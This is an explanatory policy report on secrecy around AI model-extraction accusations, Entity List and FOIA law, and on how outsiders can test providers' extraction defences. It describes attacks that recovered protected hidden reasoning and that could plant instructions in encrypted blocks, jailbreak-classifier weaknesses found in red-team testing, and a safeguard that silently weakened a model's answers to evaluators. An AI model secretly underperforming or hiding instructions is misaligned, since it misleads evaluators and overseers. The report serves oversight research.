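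On 23 November the Commerce Department added Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, to its Entity List, along with the data-centre company Megaspeed and five others, because of the risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department did not claim any diversion had happened. The listing is not evidence that Alibaba distilled Claude. These were the first additions since October 2025, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*, so the department has added no company to the list for distillation since the accusations of February 2026.

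| Measure | What the public can see | What stays confidential | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | A general accusation and a list of promised steps | The firms' names and the evidence | Ordinary questioning by Congress |
| September advisory | Six firms' names, the models they targeted, methods and defences | The underlying records | Ordinary questioning by Congress |
| H.R. 8283, if passed | A list of attackers and best practices | What companies submit | A report to Congress and three annual updates |
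| Entity List | Names and a short reason | The evidence, some of it classified | A vote among departments; a listed firm can ask for removal |

H.R. 8283 would provide the most oversight, because officials would have to apply one method to every case and defend their findings each year. Just Security adds that the debate has so far depended on disclosures by the companies that allege extraction. But those companies would supply much of the evidence for the bill's new assessment too. If members of Congress saw only the government's summary, they would be little better able than the public to find a mistake.

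### Legal grounds for official secrecy

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless an exemption applies. Several exemptions could cover records about extraction:

- Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that a company gives the government.
- Exemption 7(E) protects investigative techniques in law-enforcement records.
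- Exemption 1 protects properly classified information. A separate law requires the Director of National Intelligence to protect intelligence sources and methods.
- The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts the cyber-threat indicators that companies share with the government under it.

Exemption 7(E) of the Freedom of Information Act resembles the security argument for secret thresholds, while Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information can qualify under Exemption 4 if its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. The owner does not have to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm.

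Agencies could therefore use Exemption 4 to withhold the figures that wrongly flagged customers most need. If a provider gave an agency its false positive rate for account bans under a promise of secrecy, the agency could argue that the rate was confidential commercial information, even though extractors would learn almost nothing useful from it. If the agency had measured the rate itself, Exemption 4 would be a much weaker reason to withhold it.

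The 2015 Act may protect companies less than they hope. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service. Using stolen credentials to extract a model would probably count as a threat, but a student paying for one account and training a small model on the answers probably would not. The Act also requires companies to remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. It was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

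The Freedom of Information Act gives requesters some protection against excessive secrecy. An agency must release the parts of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, and a requester can sue. The judge may then read the disputed pages in private. Requesters cannot use the Act to get records that only a company or Congress holds, because it covers neither.

### The comparison with tax audits

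The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has for decades kept secret the formula it uses to score tax returns, which estimates how likely an audit is to change the tax owed. Since 1981, the law has allowed the IRS to withhold its standards for selecting returns to audit if disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. AI providers hide their detection thresholds for much the same reason.

The IRS also audits a random sample of returns and uses the results to estimate how much tax people fail to pay and to update the formula. A provider that relied only on its own flags would have no similar way to find what it had missed.

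Secret selection has still led to unfair results. In 2023 a team led by Stanford University researchers, with access to confidential tax records, estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Individual taxpayers could not have discovered this from their own audits.

The comparison fails when the government makes its decision. A high score leads only to an audit, in which the taxpayer learns which items are in question and can produce receipts. If they disagree with the result, they can go to the IRS's Independent Office of Appeals, and normally have 90 days to take the case to the US Tax Court without paying first. They do not need the formula, because the dispute is about the tax owed, not why the IRS chose that return.

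An AI provider may instead ban an account as soon as its staff accept the flag. The customer can then argue only after losing the service, and has no statutory right in the United States to an independent appeal. The tax precedent supports keeping the rule for choosing which accounts to examine secret, but gives little support for keeping the reasons for a ban secret.

### The accusation about Kimi K3

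On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of distilling Claude Fable to build its new model, Kimi K3. He wrote on X that Moonshot had a "sophisticated internal platform" for large-scale distillation and switched access methods to avoid detection. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he also claimed the company had used banned Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that Washington threatened sanctions.

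Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, although Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), China has rejected the wider allegations of distillation and promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses them to contain its AI industry.

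The press reports of Kratsios's post mention no logs, account records or request counts, but public dates allow a limited check of his claim. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and K3 was already unsettling American technology stocks in the week before the accusation. Unless Moonshot had earlier access to Fable, it had only about five or six weeks to collect answers and train on them. That may be enough time for a last round of fine-tuning, but Fable's answers probably contributed little to K3's pretraining. The phrase "distilled Fable to build K3" could therefore describe anything from a small late improvement to a large part of the model's abilities.

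OpenAI partly attributed the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot. This gives the accusation some support by making it more believable that Moonshot habitually uses distillation. But the campaign targeted OpenAI's models and peaked after K3 had appeared, so it does not confirm that Moonshot used Fable or that K3 benefited.

Outside analysts can also compare K3's answers with Claude's. A close resemblance would be weak evidence, because Moonshot could have trained K3 on Claude's style from text on the public internet or from conversations it bought from resellers. If Fable's outputs carried a watermark, finding it in K3's answers would be stronger evidence. Anthropic could let an outside expert check for the watermark without publishing its pattern.

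### The accusation against Alibaba

Anthropic reported Alibaba to Congress in June 2026. The campaign Anthropic made public in September ran from May to July, so the June report cannot have covered all of it.

The September figures are at least plausible. Over 92 days, 151 million exchanges come to about 1.6 million a day. A pool of 5,000 accounts, about the size of the one Anthropic banned, could handle that with some 330 exchanges per account each day, which is easy for a program. But this calculation only shows that Anthropic's numbers are consistent with each other. Outsiders can't confirm that the exchanges happened, or that Alibaba was behind them, unless Anthropic releases more information.

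The attribution to Alibaba is harder to prove. Alibaba rents computers to other businesses, so requests from its network would not by themselves show that its own staff sent them. Payment records or employees' names would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic has privacy reasons not to publish them.

The September advisory also named Alibaba. This is independent confirmation only if the agencies and the other accuser each collected their own evidence. The White House has promised to exchange information with the companies, which makes this harder for outsiders to judge. For each firm they name, the agencies could state in a sentence, without revealing a source, whether they had evidence that did not come from an AI company.

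In November, an Alibaba spokesperson called the blacklisting of its subsidiary Apex "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to Bloomberg's *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. Sales records could disprove that claim. Alibaba would find it harder to answer an accusation of distillation as specifically without knowing which accounts Anthropic meant.

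The evidence is weakest for the agencies' broadest conclusion. CyberScoop quotes them as saying that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese firms' strategy. Counts of requests show that a company wanted the answers, but not how much its models improved. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, notes that DeepSeek made far fewer of the exchanges Anthropic reported in February than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet its models are among China's most powerful. This does not refute the agencies, because DeepSeek may have extracted more from other providers or without Anthropic noticing, but it is a good reason to want their evidence. Sokhansanj suggests that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation study how much distillation contributes.

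### Whether distillation is theft

American officials often call adversarial distillation theft, but lawyers disagree about whether it is. Kratsios distinguishes covert extraction from legitimate distillation, which he has called a "vital part" of producing open models. In *Learning or Extraction?*, Tiwari (2026) argues that distillation is "not obviously illegal", because a competitor can pay for access and stay within the rate limits while copying much of what makes a model valuable.

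Copyright gives providers little protection because American courts require a human author, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to reconsider that rule. A contract binds the customer who accepted it, but a laboratory that buys saved conversations from someone else may never have agreed to the provider's terms.

Trade-secret law is the most disputed legal ground for action against extraction. In *Compulife v. Newman*, the defendants had a hacker collect 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the court accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret and that taking so much of it with a bot could be improper. Tiwari thinks AI companies could use this reasoning, although a court would have to extend it. Sokhansanj thinks it does not cover mass distillation, because the case involved a proprietary database and alleged copying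 of software code, whereas extractors receive answers of the kind any customer can get.

Sokhansanj accepted that the case would be different if extractors could obtain full hidden reasoning, but wrote in July that there was no evidence of this. OpenAI's attack tests have since shown that attackers can recover hidden reasoning, and Anthropic says it has cut the amount that extractors take from Claude, which implies that they had been taking some. Providers work hard to hide this material, so they have a much better claim to it as a trade secret than to ordinary answers.

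Whether extraction violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, depends more on how the extractor gained access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted the law as covering entry to parts of a computer that are off limits to the user, so breaking the terms of service is generally not enough to violate it. Someone who returns under a false identity after a ban, or uses another company's credentials, faces a greater legal risk. Sokhansanj therefore wants the government to pursue fraudulent access rather than ownership of outputs, which would also avoid giving AI companies a new right to stop others from learning from text their models generated.

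The choice of word also affects how much the government can keep secret. If officials are investigating fraud or hacking, they can plausibly claim the exemption for law-enforcement techniques. If a company complains only that a paying customer trained a competing model, the complaint looks like a private contract dispute, and the government has less reason to withhold its records.

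## How outsiders can test a secret defence

Researchers who cannot get a provider's records can still send requests to its models and study the responses. They may want to know how capable or dangerous a model is, or how well its defences work. A defence can spoil a test of the model, because the researchers may not know which system produced each answer. Testing the defence means measuring how many honest customers it stops and how much extraction it misses. Outsiders can measure the first fairly well, but the second is much harder.

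### Model tests disturbed by safeguards

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that several organisations that compare AI models could not fully test Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic released it in June 2026. Most of the trouble came from the safeguards for biology and cybersecurity rather than the distillation filter, but an extraction filter that flagged test questions would cause the same difficulty.

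When the API refused a question, evaluators could count the refusal as a failure or turn on the fallback to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, which is a problem for organisations whose tests lose their value if the questions leak.

| Organisation | What got in the way | What it did | Result for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
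| Artificial Analysis | Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions | Counted both models' answers | First place, with 64.9 on its Intelligence Index |
| Vals AI | Refusals of nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions | Published scores with and without the fallback | 75.14% overall with the fallback, 74.92% without |
| Agents' Last Exam | Refusals on about 35% of tasks | Separated the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone | 22.8% on those tasks, 22.0% on all tasks |
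| ARC Prize Foundation | The 30-day retention of prompts | Declined to expose its private questions | No verified score |

Fable 5's overall score from Vals AI hardly changed, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell sharply. Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent with the fallback and 55.56 per cent when Vals AI counted refusals as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th.

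The gap of 37.62 percentage points is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so Fable 5 must have refused at least that many. On the questions it did answer, it was therefore right at least 89 per cent of the time:

55.56 ÷ (100 − 37.62) ≈ 89%

Neither published score measures Fable 5's own knowledge of science, because the higher one includes another model's answers and the lower one counts refusals as wrong answers.

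The figures from Agents' Last Exam, which tests models on long tasks that require software tools, are harder to interpret. Fable 5 had a pass rate of 22.8 per cent on the tasks it completed alone, compared with 23.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8 per cent for Opus 4.8. On the tasks that Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5, the pass rate was 17.6 per cent. If those tasks made up 35 per cent of the total, the combined rate should be about 21 per cent, but the reported figure is 22.0. The evaluators may have grouped or weighted the tasks differently in the two calculations. Both combined rates are below that of GPT-5.5.

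Evaluators could tell Fable 5's work from Opus 4.8's only because Anthropic recorded each switch between the models. In Claude Code, that record was in a separate log, so an evaluator who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 was 100 per cent.

A provider can avoid much of this by exempting trusted evaluators from its filters. Anthropic said in 2025 that it let some users use models without its classifiers' output restrictions, after checking each organisation's legitimacy, information security and compliance with its policies. A score from an exempt version shows what the model can do, but most customers can't use that version. A score with the classifiers on is closer to what customers get, but it may go out of date as soon as Anthropic adjusts them. Ideally, an evaluator would publish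 both scores with the date of the test.

### Why a hidden change is worse than a refusal

None of these corrections would have been possible under Fable 5's original safeguard for frontier AI development, which weakened answers without telling the user. Suppose a model at full strength answers 80 per cent of a 1,000-question test correctly, and a safeguard affects 100 questions of average difficulty.

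If the safeguard refuses those 100 questions, the evaluator sees 720 correct answers, 180 wrong ones and 100 refusals. The score on the answered questions is still 80 per cent, and the score on the whole test must be between 72 and 82 per cent. If the safeguard instead silently lowers accuracy on the 100 questions to 50 per cent, the evaluator sees 770 correct answers out of 1,000 and has no way to tell that the resulting score of 77 per cent is too low.

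That mistake is more dangerous in a safety test. An evaluator might conclude that a model cannot help design a more powerful successor, when the provider has only weakened its answers to the evaluator's account because the account looked suspicious. Other users, and the provider's own staff, would still have access to the model's full ability.

WinBuzzer's *Anthropic makes Claude Fable guardrails visible* (2026) points out that visible notices help attackers as well as evaluators. A provider could partly avoid this trade-off by giving full records of its interventions to evaluators whose identity it has checked, and shorter notices to everyone else.

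Evaluators who suspected a hidden change could run the same test from a second, unconnected account. Small differences take many questions to detect, however. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a score of 77 per cent from one of 80 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, they would need about 2,900 questions for each account:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,900

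The constant 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detecting a difference. Asking both accounts the same questions would somewhat reduce the number needed. But if the provider had weakened both accounts, the comparison would not reveal it.

A provider could easily mistake this experiment for extraction, since it involves thousands of identical questions from apparently unrelated accounts. Even an ordinary benchmark resembles an extraction campaign in its volume, repetition and narrow focus, and evaluators save every answer, as an extractor would.

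Defences that never flag anyone can also interfere with tests. An evaluator may rerun a conversation with one earlier message changed, to see whether that message caused the model's decision. Anthropic's limit on altering earlier messages interferes with this experiment. The evaluator can have the API discard the model's earlier reasoning and continue, but losing that reasoning could itself change the decision, so the test would measure the combined effect of two changes.

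### Measuring wrong flags from outside

Outsiders can estimate the false positive rate of a filter that openly refuses requests without knowing how it works. They need a random sample of legitimate requests and a count of the refusals. If the filter wrongly flags a share *p* of legitimate requests, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags none of *n* requests is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a filter wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests, the chance that it flags none of 3,000 is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A tester who sends 3,000 legitimate requests and sees none flagged can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the false positive rate is below about 0.1 per cent. Anthropic claims that limit for its extraction classifier, according to The Straits Times. The upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of requests, a shortcut statisticians call the rule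 of three.

A test that allows no flags is harsh on a good filter. A filter that wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of legitimate requests, half the claimed limit, would have only a 22 per cent chance of passing 3,000 of them without a mistake. A larger sample makes for a fairer test. If a tester sent 30,000 legitimate requests and the filter flagged 15, the upper limit on the true rate would be about 0.08 per cent, which still supports Anthropic's claim.

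The result applies only to the kind of traffic in the sample. Suppose researchers who study how models reason send 1 per cent of legitimate requests. A random sample of 3,000 would then include about 30 of theirs. If the filter flagged none of those 30, its error rate for these researchers could still be as high as 9.5 per cent. To learn how the filter treats them, a tester would have to draw 3,000 requests from their work alone. The requests should also come from many customers, because 3,000 copies of one template are little better than a single test.

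Only the provider has a complete record of its traffic, so an outsider needs its cooperation to draw the sample. The provider could number all the requests from one week and let the outsider choose numbers at random. The outsider would then read the chosen requests under a duty of secrecy and decide which were legitimate, without seeing how the classifier had labelled them. This exposes some customers' prompts to the outsider. Companies and universities could instead donate their own past requests for a tester to send again, although volunteers may not be typical customers. The tester would also be sending the requests from a new account with a different history, so this method would test how the classifier handles the text but not how the provider assesses the customer.

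A provider could also publish the share of all customer requests that its classifier refuses, which it can count without deciding which requests are legitimate. Anthropic reported that a newer version of its jailbreak classifiers refused 0.05 per cent of real customers' requests. Wrong refusals cannot outnumber all refusals, and nearly all customers are honest, so the false positive rate must be about 0.05 per cent or lower. The same figure for the extraction classifier would put an upper limit on its false positive rate too. Outsiders would still have to trust Anthropic's count, but not its judgement about individual requests.

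Account bans need a separate test. If a reviewer re-examined 300 randomly chosen bans, using the customers' evidence as well as the provider's, and found no mistakes, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of all bans were wrong.

### Measuring missed extraction

Nobody has a list of the extraction that a provider failed to notice. The share it catches is

catch rate = extraction caught ÷ (extraction caught + extraction missed)

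and the provider can count only what it caught. Even that count depends on its own judgement. Toner told the Senate that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report were those that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts".

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see how many fish in a second catch have marks. A provider could do something comparable with two detectors that use unrelated evidence, such as the wording of prompts and payment records. Suppose that the wording detector finds 400 extraction accounts, the payment detector finds 300, and 200 accounts are on both lists:

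estimated total = 400 × 300 ÷ 200 = 600

Together the detectors found 500 different accounts, so about 100 escaped both. The estimate assumes that an account caught by one detector is no more likely than any other to be caught by the second. If careless extractors are easier than skilled ones for both detectors to find, as may happen in practice, the provider has missed more than 100 accounts. An outside reviewer could check the calculation from the two lists of accounts without learning how either detector works.

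A reviewer could also run mock extraction campaigns with the provider's permission. Because the reviewer knows which requests belong to each campaign, they can calculate the share of campaigns the provider caught. The staff who investigate accounts must not know which ones belong to the reviewer, or they may examine those accounts more closely. The result also covers only the methods the reviewer thought of, and real extractors may use others.

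Extractors change their methods when a defence stops them, so the reviewer should too. This adaptive testing works best when the reviewer has inside knowledge, mainly because reviewers have less time than extractors. An extraction network can probe a defence for months from thousands of accounts, while a reviewer may have a few weeks. Access to design documents and to the classifier's score for each attempt helps make up for the difference. Without that access, a failed attack is hard to interpret, because the defence may be strong or the reviewer may have run out of time.

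KultureGeek reports that Anthropic had internal and external teams test its extraction classifiers, and then fixed the weaknesses they found. This is useful evidence that outsiders have tested an extraction defence, but readers can't give the test much weight without knowing how much access the external teams had, how long they worked and how often they succeeded.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the industry, has made a similar complaint about other security claims by Anthropic. In the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she objects that the company gave no false positive rates and no comparison with existing security tools. She also argues that withholding a model even from limited independent evaluation prevents experts from checking the company's claims about it. Ajder, another expert quoted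 there, thought the claims looked substantial and rejected the idea that they were "security theatre". The two views are compatible, since a claim can be true before outsiders can confirm it.

### The disclosure about hidden reasoning

Researchers with no special access have found serious weaknesses in these defences. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (10 August 2026) details the attacks of early July that recovered protected reasoning from Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models. It builds on work by Green (2026), who showed that the encrypted blocks in which providers return this reasoning could be used outside their original context. The new research found that the blocks also worked across sessions, users and models from the same provider.

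The researchers had no copy of the original reasoning to compare with the text they recovered, so they compared lengths instead. The API reports to customers how many tokens each model used for reasoning. The researchers gave the recovered text back to the model that had produced it, measured its length in tokens, and found that the two numbers matched closely. Invented text would be unlikely to match so consistently, though a match in length does not prove that every word was correct.

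The flaw also endangered ordinary customers. Developers often publish records of their sessions, including encrypted blocks that look meaningless. The researchers showed that third parties could recover passwords and personal information from these blocks. They also described how an attacker could hide instructions in a block or use the hidden reasoning to obtain harmful material from a model. Providers' reports about extraction focus on competitors, so customers learned about this risk to themselves from outside research.

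The attacks stopped working after the researchers reported the flaw to the three companies. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI confirmed that the attacks were real. It stopped people who held another user's encrypted reasoning from recovering its contents, and added checks to hold back streamed answers that might expose reasoning. It also strengthened the separation between users, organisations and model families.

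When OpenAI described these changes at the end of September, it still had to make sure that versions of its models hosted by partner companies had the same protections as its own service. An outsider who tests a defence through only one route can easily miss such a gap.

The August fixes had also left a related weakness open. The security firm Xint found it that month, and OpenAI closed it on 23 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Xint found the weakness despite knowing the system far less well than OpenAI's staff did. OpenAI paid Xint a $6,000 reward, and Xint published its research three days after the fix. A competitor would probably pay much more for the same knowledge, so the arrangement depends partly on researchers' goodwill.

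### Ways to check a defence in confidence

Outsiders can show that a defence can fail by finding a flaw, but they need more access than an ordinary customer has to estimate how often it fails or flags honest users. Several arrangements could give them more information without making all of it public. One is confidential review, in which an outsider tests the defence, sees its details under a duty of secrecy and publishes only conclusions. Government institutes already do some of this, and AI companies have promised to let evaluators work inside the companies. Illinois SB 315 deals with audits, and the EU has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models.

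*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed protecting researchers from lawsuits and account bans. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposed cryptographic methods for proving that an organisation followed a secret rule.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer may publish | Does it cover extraction defences? |
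|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US government institutes | The company and the institute, by agreement | Prototypes, several versions of the system, documents | Conclusions and general lessons | The case below covered jailbreak defences |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on each company's agreement | Potentially the company's work as it happens | Depends on the agreement | Only if the agreement includes them |
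| Audits, as in Illinois SB 315 | In most audits, the company | Internal records | In most audits, an opinion or summary | Only if the audit's scope includes them |
| EU Code of Practice | The company, using criteria it publishes | The model, its reasoning where available, and a version with few safeguards | Findings, under the company's disclosure policy | Only indirectly |
| Safe harbour | Researchers apply or volunteer | What a customer sees | Findings, after warning the company | Yes, if its terms permit extraction tests |
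| Cryptographic commitment | No reviewer is needed to record the rule; a court or auditor can inspect it later | A sealed record, and the rule if the provider opens it | Whether the rule matches the record | It can cover any rule the provider commits to |

*Anthropic Enhances AI Security Through Collaboration with US and UK Institutes* (Zhang, 2025) summarises Anthropic's account of a confidential review. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined several versions of Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found that attackers could trick an early version with hidden instructions and could disguise forbidden requests. Anthropic patched the weaknesses and redesigned part of the system to prevent similar ones. Anthropic concluded that testers needed extensive access, including documents and systems not yet released, to find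 the more sophisticated problems.

Extraction classifiers could go through the same process. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists both institutes, along with the non-profit evaluator METR, among the organisations that have tested its models, so the working relationships already exist. The American institute would be in an awkward position, however, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also maintains the Entity List. A finding by the institute that a detector was accurate would strengthen the case for sanctions that its own department might impose. The British institute has less at stake in that dispute.

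Evaluators embedded in a company for months could ask why a threshold changed or read a week's appeals, which a visitor testing one version cannot do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. But Amodei made the pledge as part of a plan to control the pace of AI development. Evaluators chosen for that purpose may concentrate on dangerous abilities and never look at wrongly banned accounts, unless their agreements include that task.

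A company can decline a voluntary review or end it when the findings become embarrassing, but it has less freedom to avoid an audit required by law. In most such audits the company hires and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to be lenient. If audits under Illinois SB 315 check whether developers follow their own safety plans, the audits' usefulness for testing extraction defences will depend on how those plans are worded. A company that promised only "appropriate measures" could pass without anyone counting its defences' mistakes. If a company promised a false positive rate below 0.1 per cent, the auditor could check that against a sample.

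The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree, with some exceptions, to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the reasoning where it is available and a version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to take legal or technical action against evaluators who test in good faith and follow certain conditions. These duties would have helped the organisations that struggled to test Fable 5. However, the code is about severe risks such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, so it does not clearly make anyone responsible for counting customers wrongly flagged for extraction. Companies also have a motive to approve only a few evaluators, because evaluators would receive the reasoning that extractors want.

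Longpre and colleagues propose a safe harbour that would let more people test defences. Its legal part is a promise by companies not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and its technical part protects those researchers' accounts from suspension. Independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies, and suspended researchers could appeal. Anyone who tests an extraction defence needs both protections, because a realistic test may break the provider's terms and will look like extraction to its detectors.

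Extractors could also pose as researchers. A provider could reduce that risk by asking researchers to register the test in advance, delete any reasoning they recover, and stay under a limit on requests. A limit of 3,000 requests would be enough for the simple false positive test, and is about 2% of the 150,000 exchanges in the smallest campaign that Anthropic reported in February. A realistic mock campaign would need a higher limit and closer supervision.

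Kroll and colleagues' proposal does not require the provider to trust a researcher with anything at first. A cryptographic commitment is like a sealed envelope. The provider joins the text of its rule to a long random number and publishes a fingerprint of the two:

fingerprint = hash(rule, random number)

A hash function turns any text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work out the text from the code or find a different text with the same code. A provider can publish the code for a secret rule combined with a random number. If a customer later disputes a ban, the provider can show the rule and the number to a judge, who recalculates the code. If it matches the published one, the provider has not rewritten the rule since the dispute began.

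The random number matters because detection rules can be easy to guess. If the provider published a fingerprint of only the rule "flag more than 600 requests an hour", an extractor could calculate the fingerprint for every limit from 1 to 10,000 in less than a second and see which one matched. If the fingerprint also covered a long random number, the extractor would have to guess that number too.

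Commitments are more powerful when combined with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A provider could prove to a banned customer that the committed rule, applied to the customer's records, led to the ban. The customer would know that the provider had not made an exception for them, but would not see the rule. Such proofs take far more computation than applying the rule, so they would suit a rule that checks a few account signals better than a large classifier that reads every request.

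These methods prove that a provider followed its rule, but not that the rule was good. A provider could commit to banning everyone who shares a payment card and prove that it treated them all alike, including honest laboratories whose staff share one. A proof also cannot show that the records were accurate, so if a thief used a customer's credentials, that customer would still need a human reviewer.

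Even without zero-knowledge proofs, commitments would make other kinds of testing more useful. Providers adjust their classifiers often, so a good test result from March may not apply to the version that flags a customer in June. If the provider published a fingerprint of every version, a confidential reviewer could state which one they had tested. The notice to a flagged customer could include the fingerprint of the version that flagged them, so the customer could see whether anyone had tested it. An extractor who read the same notice would learn only that the classifier had changed.
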